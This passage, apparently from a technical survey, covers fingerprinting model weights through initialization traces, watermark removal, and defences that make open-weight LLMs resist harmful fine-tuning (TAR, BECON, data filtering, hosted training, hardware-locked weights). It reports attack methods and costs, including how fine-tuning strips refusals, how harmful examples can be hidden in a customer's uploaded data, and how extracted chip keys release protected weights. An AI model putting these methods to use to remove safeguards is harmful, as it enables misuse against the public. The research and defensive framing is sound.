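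Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the real proof always passes and that nobody else can efficiently produce one that does, even with access to all the weights. The second result assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography, are hard. They also prove that networks with and without the secret are statistically close, so even someone with unlimited computing power could tell them apart with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The secret's original purpose may be harmful, since it lets a dishonest trainer produce pairs of very different inputs that the network treats alike. Used as a proof of ownership, it protects against the invented keys described earlier, because a forger cannot find a suitable z for weights that already exist.

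A user could also retrain every layer except the first for a new task, and the owner's proof would still work as long as the retrained layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The theorem places no other restriction on these layers. Because z and the all-zero input are almost identical after the first layer, any later layers that meet this condition will give them similar outputs.

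None of the guarantees covers removal, and changing the first layer easily removes the mark. Suppose z has 10,000 entries equal to 1 or −1, and an attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to first-layer weights of typical size 1. The noise changes the weights' dot product with z by about 1, because √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, which is enough to destroy a cancellation that must be very precise to count as proof. Noise of 1% should hardly affect the network's accuracy. The attacker does not need to know z or even whether the network has a mark, and a user who unfreezes the first layer during ordinary fine-tuning could erase the mark by accident.

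## Traces of initialization that survive training

The ownership proof by Bogdanov and colleagues works only while the first layer keeps its random starting weights, and most of the marks in earlier sections faded during fine-tuning. Even so, extensive training may not overwrite everything a network once held. Every network starts with random weights, so researchers can check for traces of them after training and use any they find as a fingerprint.

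### How a starting value can survive

Training cannot start with all weights equal. Two neurons with the same weights would produce the same output and receive the same gradient, so they would stay identical. Engineers therefore set the weights to small random numbers. A pseudorandom number generator computes these numbers from a seed, an integer such as 42, and produces the same numbers whenever the seed and settings are the same.

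If the training run uses weight decay, these starting values shrink at every step. Write w₀ for a weight's starting value, λ for the strength of the decay and Ση for the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The final weight is then approximately

w = e^(−λΣη) · w₀ + the accumulated updates

With a weight decay λ of 0.1 and an average learning rate η of 0.0003 over 143,000 steps, λΣη is 4.29, so decay leaves e^−4.29, or about 1.4%, of a weight's starting value. The gradient updates are normally much larger than this remainder. But a weight that receives no gradient only decays, so it ends at 1.4% of its original value.

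Language models can contain weights that no text ever uses. The embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token, and the model looks up a token's row whenever the token appears in its input. Engineers often add spare rows to give the matrix a size that suits the hardware. Pythia-160M, a small research model, has 50,304 rows for 50,277 tokens, so 27 rows are spare.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined these padding rows while preparing an experiment on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. They needed models that differed in their starting weights, and three published variants of Pythia-160M supposedly did. At step 0 the variants' weights did differ from the original's, but at step 1 they matched them exactly, apparently because something had reset them. To confirm that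 the finished variants descended from the reset weights, the researchers compared each padding row at step 1 with the same row at the end of training. The rows had shrunk but still pointed in the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997. (A similarity of 1 means that one list of numbers is an exact positive multiple of the other.)

Padding rows in some of the team's own retrained models had shrunk more than expected, which led the team to discover that a newer version of the training software lowered the learning rate more slowly. This raised Ση by about 6%, which in the example above would leave 1.1% of the starting value instead of 1.4%.

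Padding rows show that training does not overwrite everything, but the model does not use them. It is harder to determine whether the weights that it uses also retain traces of their initialization.

### Recovering the seed of a released model

*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, gives evidence that traces of initialization survive training. Using only the published weights of open models, the investigators looked for traces of the starting values, then searched for the seed and type of chip that would reproduce them.

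The chip affects the initial weights because it fills them using many parallel threads, each with its own sequence of random numbers. If three threads take turns, a row of weights begins a₁, b₁, c₁, a₂, b₂, c₂. With four, it begins a₁, b₁, c₁, d₁, a₂, b₂. The seed is the same, but most of the numbers end up in different places. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) reports that a large initialization uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores. A chip with 132 cores therefore uses 270,336 threads, and one with 152 uses 311,296.

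Some weights, such as those for words that never occurred in training, keep their starting values almost exactly, while the rest keep only a weak statistical relationship to their starting values. Investigators searched for the seed and thread count that best reproduced the surviving pattern, then tested them on weights left out of the search.

A search over roughly 6 trillion combinations is bound to find some close matches by chance. The largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution is around √(2 ln N), which is 7.7 for 6 trillion draws. Unemployment Labs similarly expects the best chance match to reach about 8 standard deviations (sigma). The strongest evidence it reports for each of six recent models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test it reports was 20 sigma.

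These figures measure certainty, and they can be very high even when little of the starting weights is left. A correlation of r across n weights lies about r√n sigma above chance. In the earlier example, 1.4% of each starting value remained. If the updates are unrelated to the starting values and the weights end up about as large as they began, the correlation is about 0.014. A trace this weak is too small to detect in any single weight, but across 100 million weights it lies about 140 sigma above chance.

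The method's result agreed with the developer's disclosure for all 24 models whose hardware had been disclosed. The investigators reproduced the match on physical chips for two of the six recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. They found no NVIDIA pattern in LongCat-2.0, whose developer says it used other hardware.

These were full-scale commercial training runs. For five of the six models, Unemployment Labs estimates that training used roughly 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months, though it assumes that each model was initialized and trained on the same kind of chip. The traces can also reveal later changes to a model. Kimi K2.7-Code has the pattern of the older Kimi models it was built on, except in a small part that matches a newer chip. Its developer, Moonshot, presumably added and initialized that part later.

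The method identifies how a developer created the starting weights, which may have happened on a different machine from the one used for training. The type of chip is also not always certain, because a specially configured AMD chip can produce the same layout as an NVIDIA chip. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the investigators found 377 values on which the two manufacturers' arithmetic differs; the published weights matched NVIDIA's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none. This test could not determine the manufacturer for the other five models, though Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely. These uncertainties do not weaken the evidence for persistence, because a match with either chip's output would mean that traces of the starting values had survived.

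### Seed fingerprints in what a network computes

A correlation of 0.014 in the weights need not have any noticeable effect on what the network does. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect of the seed on the network's internal responses. They first showed that untrained language models are already strongly biased towards particular tokens. When they fed random tokens to a 1.2-billion-parameter model started from seed 42, its top prediction was token 23,062 for as many as 6.35% of inputs. With seed 43, a different token came top for as many as 10.2%. An unbiased model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 would rank each token first about 0.002% of the time. The bias arises because the untrained layers push the representations of different inputs towards a common direction, which depends on the random weights.

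Their test, SeedPrint, checks whether two models share such a bias:

1. Feed both models the same random inputs and record the numbers in the last hidden layer, just before the token scores.
2. Keep the positions in that layer where both models have unusually high average values.
3. At each of these positions, rank the inputs by each model's response and compare the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of input pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.
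4. Test whether these values are higher than the same procedure gives for random noise. A p-value below 0.01 counts as shared lineage.

If one model ranks three inputs A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 1/3. Related models usually have much smaller tau values, but the test combines many positions. The test needs access to the hidden layer, so an owner who can only see a model's text output could not use it.

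Li, Tong and colleagues trained four 12-layer models from different seeds on about 10 billion tokens each, with the same data in the same order. Each finished model matched its own starting weights, with p-values from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. Four comparisons between a finished model and the starting weights from another seed gave p-values from 0.035 to 0.49, so none counted as a match. Identical training data did not make the fingerprints converge, but four unrelated pairs are too few to establish the false-alarm rate.

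They then trained one of these models further on children's stories or computer code. The p-values between the model and its descendants were 8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹, while unrelated models trained further on the same data gave 0.90 and 0.83. They also tested public models that other developers had built from Llama-2-7B:

| Descendant of Llama-2-7B | Tokens of further training | p-value |
|---|---|---|
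| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Meditron | 48 billion | 0.0005 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.002 |

Li, Tong and colleagues warn against ranking p-values below about 10⁻²⁰, since all of them are decisive. The evidence in the last two rows is much weaker, although it still passes the test after further training equal to a quarter of Llama 2's original run.

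All the comparisons after further training use a fully trained model as the reference. Llama-2-7B's descendants inherited both what it had learned from 2 trillion tokens and any remaining effect of its random initialization. Either could produce the match, so these results show that ancestry remains detectable. The evidence that the starting weights themselves still affect the hidden layer comes from the four small models, after 10 billion tokens of training.

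### Why the seed fades from behaviour

Text generated by a model contains much less evidence of the model's seed. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three 1-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They then trained classifiers to identify which model had written a text. A classifier that counted word frequencies was right 38.0% of the time and a pretrained language model was right 39.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the texts came from six public models trained on different data, the better classifier was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

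Even this small effect of the seed shrank with training. Suzuki and colleagues trained more sets of models on 1 trillion tokens and tested them at six points from 10 billion tokens onwards. Models with different starting weights became harder to tell apart over time, and so did models that had read the same data in a different order.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) asked how the training method affects forgetting. They multiplied the starting weights of small image networks by different factors, trained the networks on CIFAR-10, and measured how much the final accuracy varied. Their results concern the scale of the starting weights and do not directly concern the seed.

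With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network fit its training images almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs left the gap essentially unchanged. With Adam and two other adaptive methods, accuracy varied by only four to five points. Well-tuned gradient descent, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images, eliminated the variation and reached 94.2% accuracy.

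Das and colleagues reject the number of epochs as a measure of forgetting. For weight decay they use λΣη, the decay coefficient times the sum of the learning rates, which also determines how far a padding row shrinks. So weight decay can remove the effect of the initial scale on accuracy while leaving the direction of a padding row intact.

The findings are compatible because training constrains a model's behaviour without constraining every weight. Models that learn from the same data move towards the same word probabilities, so their texts become more alike. But many different weight settings produce those probabilities, and training does almost nothing to bring two models' weights together in the flat directions discussed earlier. A remnant of the starting values can stay there without affecting the text. A trace of the starting values is also much easier to detect in hundreds of millions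 of weights than in a few hundred words.

The seed may still affect how a model responds to further training. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher with a favourite animal, and counted how often the student preferred that animal more strongly than every control did. Among Pythia models, this happened in 47% of runs when teacher and student shared starting weights but were trained on the data in a different order, and in 16% when they shared the data order but not the starting weights. This suggests that initialization still had an effect after 143,000 training steps, but in a second family, OLMo, the figure was 37% for models that shared only their starting weights and 48% for those that shared only their training data.

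In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animals by training them on lists of random numbers and leaving certain numbers out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed between seeds and data orders of the same training recipe. This preliminary result shows that separate runs produce different models, but it is not enough to recover the starting weights.

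### The Pangu dispute

Fingerprints already feature in public accusations. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The group calculated the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer of both models and found that the layer-by-layer profiles had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model, and said that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

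The main methodological objection to Intrinsic Fingerprint is that similar designs and training recipes can give two models similar profiles. Li, Tong and colleagues later tested it alongside their own method. Intrinsic Fingerprint gave a score of 0.950, higher than Pangu's, to a model with a different seed and no shared ancestry. After further training on code, a true descendant scored only 0.489, compared with 0.445 for an unrelated model.

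Those were 12-layer models, and a high correlation between such short profiles can easily arise by chance. The descendants of Llama-2-7B, which are larger, scored between 0.948 and 1.000, but that test included no unrelated models. We don't know how often unrelated models of Pangu's size score above 0.9, so the Pangu figure is hard to interpret and doesn't settle whether the accusation is true.

Other weight fingerprints have better published results. *AWM* (2025), which compares the weight matrices of two models, perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs in a set of 150. But fewer than 150 of those pairs were unrelated, so even a result with no false alarms cannot rule out a true false-alarm rate of 2%. An accuser who searches thousands of public models for a match needs a much lower rate.

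### What fingerprints cannot do

A fingerprint cannot carry a message the owner chooses, because the random generator and the training determine what it contains. An owner could choose a seed that encodes a name or a date, but would have to do so before training, and the result would be a watermark by the definition used here. A fingerprint also cannot distinguish copies given to different customers, because they all come from the same training run and contain the same traces.

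A shared fingerprint also doesn't show which model was copied, since either could descend from the other, or both from a third. Shared starting weights are even weaker evidence of copying, because anyone who uses the same seed, software and type of chip can recreate them. Some published variants of Pythia-160M have exactly the same initial weights as the original, but their developers trained them separately on reordered data. Similarly, the seed recovered from Kimi K3.1-Pro is the same as Kimi K3's, but Unemployment Labs says only that the newer model may be a version of K3 with further training.

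To establish priority, an owner needs dated evidence from outside the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud describe how a developer can verifiably commit to a random seed before training, as part of a system for proving which data produced a model. If dated, such a commitment would show that the owner had the seed by that date, as registration does for a key.

Most of the evidence on erasure comes from ordinary changes to a model. *SeedPrints*, a 2026 conference paper on the same kind of seed test, reports that the fingerprint stays detectable after changes to the weights and to the training data. That supports durability, but the studies of further training do not test resistance to deliberate removal. The closest evidence on whether erasure harms a model comes from Das and colleagues, whose recipe for removing the effect of the initial scale also improved accuracy. The padding rows hold the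 best-preserved trace, but the model never uses them, so erasing that trace would not reduce accuracy.

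## Making a model resist unwanted training

Besides watermarks, an owner may want to protect a model's safeguards from retraining. Examples include training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests or that removes its knowledge of weapons. Anyone who holds the weights can train away either a watermark or a safeguard. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary refusal training breaks down after a handful of fine-tuning steps. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that resist one kind of training but remain easy to train in every other way.

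### What the owner is asking for

Write N(θ, D) for the number of training steps it takes to reach a chosen level of skill on data D, starting from weights θ. Let θ₀ be the ordinary model and θ_R the resistant one. The owner wants three things:

1. N(θ_R, unwanted data) exceeds the attacker's budget, whatever training method the attacker picks.
2. N(θ_R, useful data) is about the same as N(θ₀, useful data).
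3. Before any further training, θ_R does about as well as θ₀ on everything except the unwanted task.

For a watermark, the first condition depends on how many training steps it takes for the owner's test to fail. Overwriting the weights with noise would satisfy only this condition, while releasing the ordinary model would satisfy only the other two. The zero-gradient networks of Goldwasser and colleagues satisfy the first and third conditions against gradient descent, but they cannot learn anything useful either.

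The conditions are hard to combine because gradient descent applies the same update rule to every dataset. Any resistance has to come from differences between the gradients of useful and unwanted data. A chemistry student and someone who wants to poison people would both fine-tune on data that requires the model to understand questions, recall chemistry and write clearly. Both datasets therefore change many of the same weights, and slowing changes to those weights slows training for both users.

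### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues rehearse the attack while building the safeguard. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. In each round, it copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how much of the unwanted ability has returned. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. Training minimises

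λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

E is an average over simulated attacks of up to 64 steps. L_TR is low when the attacked copy still lacks the unwanted ability. L_retain is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and its internal activations on that text stay close to those of the starting model. The two λs set how much each loss counts. Tracing how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computation, so TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it to the original weights. Gan and colleagues use the same shortcut to strengthen trigger sets.

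The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high prediction loss on hazardous text, the attacker's loss rose sharply for a few steps and then fell. When they instead rewarded high entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability widely over the possible next words, the attacker made little progress at any point in the simulated attack.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps. The scores come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test that uses expert knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Guessing would give a score of 25%.

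| Domain | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | Best earlier method after attack | Unrelated subjects: undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept most of the hazardous knowledge inaccessible in these tests, but it lowered scores in unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

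The attacks' results also varied between runs, which the averages don't show. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original biosecurity attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. For each attack, the best run brought the score above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. An attacker can keep the best run, so an average is the wrong measure of security.

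Qi and colleagues also found damage the original tests had missed. The protected model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It complied with 18.8% of the harmful requests in one test, up from 4.3% before TAR. So the released model failed the third condition badly and met the first only against some runs of an attack.

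### Slowing gradient descent on one task only

Another approach makes gradient descent slow on the unwanted task by changing the shape of its loss. Take a loss with two directions:

L(x, y) = ½(ax² + by²)

Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa and y by 1 − ηb, where η is the learning rate. If a is the larger curvature and η is above 2/a, x overshoots by more at every step and training fails. The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate, and the flattest determines how long training takes. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest:

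κ = σ_max / σ_min

σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a bowl-shaped loss and a learning rate of 1/σ_max, the squared distance to the minimum after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its initial value.

Suppose training starts at x = 1 and y = 1:

- With a = 2 and b = 1, κ is 2 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first step takes x to 0, and every step halves y. After ten steps, y is about 0.001.
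- With a = 1,000 and b = 1, κ is 1,000 and the learning rate is 0.001. The first step again takes x to 0, but each step multiplies y by only 0.999. After ten steps, y is still 0.99, and halving it takes 693 steps. Going back to a learning rate of 0.5 would multiply x by −499 at every step.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, try to raise κ for a harmful task without raising it for a useful one. They assume the attacker keeps the network's features fixed and trains only a new last layer. The curvature for each feature then depends on how large that feature is across the data, so the owner can change κ by rescaling features.

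For example, suppose the curvatures for two features are 100 and 1 on the useful data, and 1 and 100 on the harmful data. Both tasks have κ = 100. Shrinking the first feature to a tenth of its size divides its curvature by 100. The useful task then has curvatures of 1 and 1, so κ = 1, while the harmful task has 0.01 and 100, so κ = 10,000. But if the harmful data also had curvatures of 100 and 1, the same change would make both tasks easier. Zheng and colleagues show that how far two tasks can be separated depends on the angles between the main directions in which their data vary. If those directions line up perfectly, no choice of features can fully achieve both aims.

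The largest experiments used ImageNet as the useful task and recognising car models as a stand-in for the harmful one. In a vision transformer, κ for the car task rose about eightfold, κ for ImageNet fell by two thirds, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.8%. In an 18-layer network, κ for the car task rose only 2.4-fold and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. The number of training steps grows roughly in proportion to κ, so even the better result would make an attacker train about eight times as long, which still takes very little compute for a single layer. The theory also doesn't cover an attacker who retrains the other layers too.

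### Why a high condition number is not enough

In the second example above, the loss falls from 500.5 to about 0.5 after one step, because nearly all of it came from the steep direction. The weights are still far from the minimum, as the theory predicts, but the loss may already be low enough for the attacker's purposes.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that depend on the size of the gradient as well as the condition number κ. Slow learning requires both a high κ and a small gradient around the released weights, which the paper calls a plateau. Its method, BECON, raises an estimate of κ on harmful data and penalises any fall in the loss on that data after one simulated training step on it. Xue and colleagues use a penalty of the same form in OpenMark to stop a reversed watermark from becoming easier to learn.

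In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a customer's fine-tuning data for Llama-2-7B was 20% harmful. Without a defence, the resulting model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Raising κ alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau alone reduced it to 10.4%, and both together reduced it to 3.7%.

They also tested an attacker who has the weights and trains the model only on harmful data. The table gives the share of harmful answers after different numbers of passes through the data. RepNoise is an earlier defence that pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise.

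| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

All three end with nearly the same result. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. The protected model remains fairly easy to train for other purposes. After fine-tuning, it sorted news articles with 88.5% accuracy, against 84.1% for an unprotected model, but its accuracy on school mathematics was 16.0%, against 18.2%. Before any fine-tuning, the protected model had lost about four points on two of four general tests.

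Slowing every kind of training is much easier. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecDef, a method that greatly increases the curvature of the loss while barely changing the model's outputs. Applying it to a model with 20 billion parameters takes less than 15 seconds. At high enough settings, ordinary fine-tuning ruined the model before it learned the unwanted task. But SpecDef doesn't meet the second condition at all, because honest users can't fine-tune the model either.

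Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands such a defence can restore fast training, with an amount of work that grows only linearly with the size of the model. They argue that this applies to any defence that works by slowing convergence, including their own. Watermarks that leave a network's function unchanged have a similar weakness. If the owner can alter the weights without changing the outputs, an attacker can also undo the alteration without changing the outputs.

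### When the attacker keeps training

The owner has to choose the defence before release, and the attacker chooses how long to train afterwards. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences with this in mind. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process, much as some watermark designs try to make removal reduce accuracy. All fifteen are designed for a limited attacker, such as one who moves the weights a bounded distance or trains for a few steps. Gan's protected neighbourhood and Bansal's certificate have the same limit.

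Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four open-weight models, using three learning rates and a single dataset of 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after three passes through the data than at release. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1 by how useful the answers were to someone making a harmful request, rose by an average of 0.37. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one with 0.528.

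One defence, VAA, held on one model. It gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model currently handles worst, and it kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness score below 0.07 throughout. However, the defended model was already much less capable at release, scoring 0.43 on general tests compared with 0.66 for the undefended version. In some other runs, the attack restored harmful behaviour but damaged the model. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, for example, harmfulness ended at 0.24 while the general score fell from 0.46 to 0.26, making the model less useful to an attacker who wanted a capable assistant. Each run used one random seed and only three training passes, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not hold with other seeds or longer training.

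Defences are difficult to compare across papers because attacks, assumptions and measures vary, according to *TamperBench* (2026), which runs nine attacks on 21 open-weight models in one framework. *TamperTest* measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning, because testing only at the start and end can miss the point at which a defence failed. Qi and colleagues suggest the ratings for safes as a model. A TL-15 safe is rated to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A defence rated for the amount and kind of training it withstands could be useful without being permanent.

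### Leaving the knowledge out

The defences described so far try to hide or suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed texts related to biological threats from the training data, leaving less to recover. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

A first filter flagged documents that contained enough blocklisted terms to need a closer look, which were fewer than a tenth of the total. In the less strict version, a small classifier then selected which flagged documents from the final phase of training to keep. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase and 9.4% from the final one. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated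 abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading method for suppressing knowledge after training. This fits the idea that later training can easily uncover knowledge that a model has only learned to suppress.

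Rosati and colleagues report a much smaller advantage for filtering. They counted the training steps a model needed to score above 60% on the biology part of WMDP. At their highest learning rate, an undefended Llama model took 10 steps, models with nine defences added after training took 20 to 66, and a filtered Deep Ignorance model took about 126. Filtering still came first among the earlier defences, but it lasted only about twice as long as TAR. The scoring may explain part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. A model might pass 60% on the original version partly by getting better at guessing.

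Even a 10,000-step attack costs little. The attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size, so it is unclear whether a model a hundred times larger would be proportionally harder to attack.

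A filtered model can also still use hazardous information that somebody supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a relevant passage, it answered questions about the passage well. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but none of their models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. Filtering withholds the same knowledge from a vaccine researcher as from a terrorist, so the researcher would also have to supply it. As with null embedding, the model's owner must choose filtering before training begins.

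### Restoring an ability and erasing a mark

An attacker who wants to remove a safeguard knows which behavior they want to restore, so they can collect examples of it, train on them, and check their progress with a public test. Without the key, an attacker who wants to remove a watermark has no such examples and can't tell when the mark is gone. They may stop too early, or train far longer than necessary and damage the model. The secrecy proofs turn this advantage for the defender into a guarantee.

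In other respects, a watermark's owner is worse off than a developer who filters training data. Undoing filtering requires teaching the model information it never had, which takes a large body of relevant text. Erasing a watermark requires no new information, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text can make a text watermark unreliable. Watermarks also have no equivalent of filtering, because filtering works by keeping information out of the weights and a watermark has to be in them.

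Safeguards and text watermarks also differ in how easily useful data can be separated from unwanted data. Few users need data about weapons, so a safeguard's owner can try to slow training on that data without slowing other training. Trigger sets share this advantage, since a user's data rarely resembles the triggers. But with a text watermark, the same unmarked text teaches the user's task and trains away the watermark's bias, so the owner has no separate dataset on which to slow training. The owner can only try to make the watermark fade more slowly than the model learns the user's task, as OpenMark does with modest success.

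### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

An owner can also keep the weights and offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, and the owner trains and runs a copy of the model. An attacker then controls the data but no other part of the training, such as the learning rate or the number of steps. The owner can screen the data, mix in safety examples and test the result before anyone uses it.

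Such resistance makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a customer who submits 1,000 examples, mostly mathematics problems, with harmful examples hidden among them. When a quarter of the examples were harmful, an undefended Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 27.9% of malicious prompts after fine-tuning, and the BECON defense reduced that rate to 7.1%. Qi and colleagues note that customers can use fine-tuning services to remove safeguards from closed models, and that providers may find such misuse hard to monitor.

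For text watermarks, hosting the model works much better. The provider controls the sampling program and can apply the green-list bias to every fine-tuned version, however the customer's data changed the weights. Hosting also makes piracy harder, because a customer who trains a rival trigger set into a hosted copy never holds the weights, and the provider has a record of the training job. A customer can still train a separate model on the hosted model's outputs.

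The user gives up most of what makes open weights attractive. They have to send their data to the provider and accept its prices and training methods. They can't run the model offline, examine its weights or merge it with another model, and the provider can withdraw the model at any time.

### Weights locked to approved hardware

Some customers insist on running a model on their own machines, often to keep data within a country's borders. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released a standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the standard, which OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says "protects the model from the customer." The customer receives encrypted weights. Before the model can run, the customer's processors have to produce signed evidence identifying the hardware and the program it is running.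 A key broker checks that the signatures are valid and the evidence is fresh, then sends a decryption key that only that program can use. If the conditions change later, the model's builder can withdraw access.

Because the key goes to a specific program, a builder could in principle approve one that runs the model but cannot train it, or one that trains it within set limits and then checks the watermark. The customer's data could stay on the customer's machines, an advantage over hosted fine-tuning. But the customer can use only approved hardware and software, and may lose access to a model they depend on. This approach also doesn't help researchers who want to study or rebuild the model freely, because they cannot read the weights.

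The standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 automated checks test the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors, so passing them is not evidence that a real machine is secure.

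Physical attacks on this kind of hardware are also well documented, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved them. If an attacker extracts a signing key from a chip, the broker cannot distinguish the attacker's signature from a genuine one and will release the weights. The attacker can then train the model like any other downloaded model.
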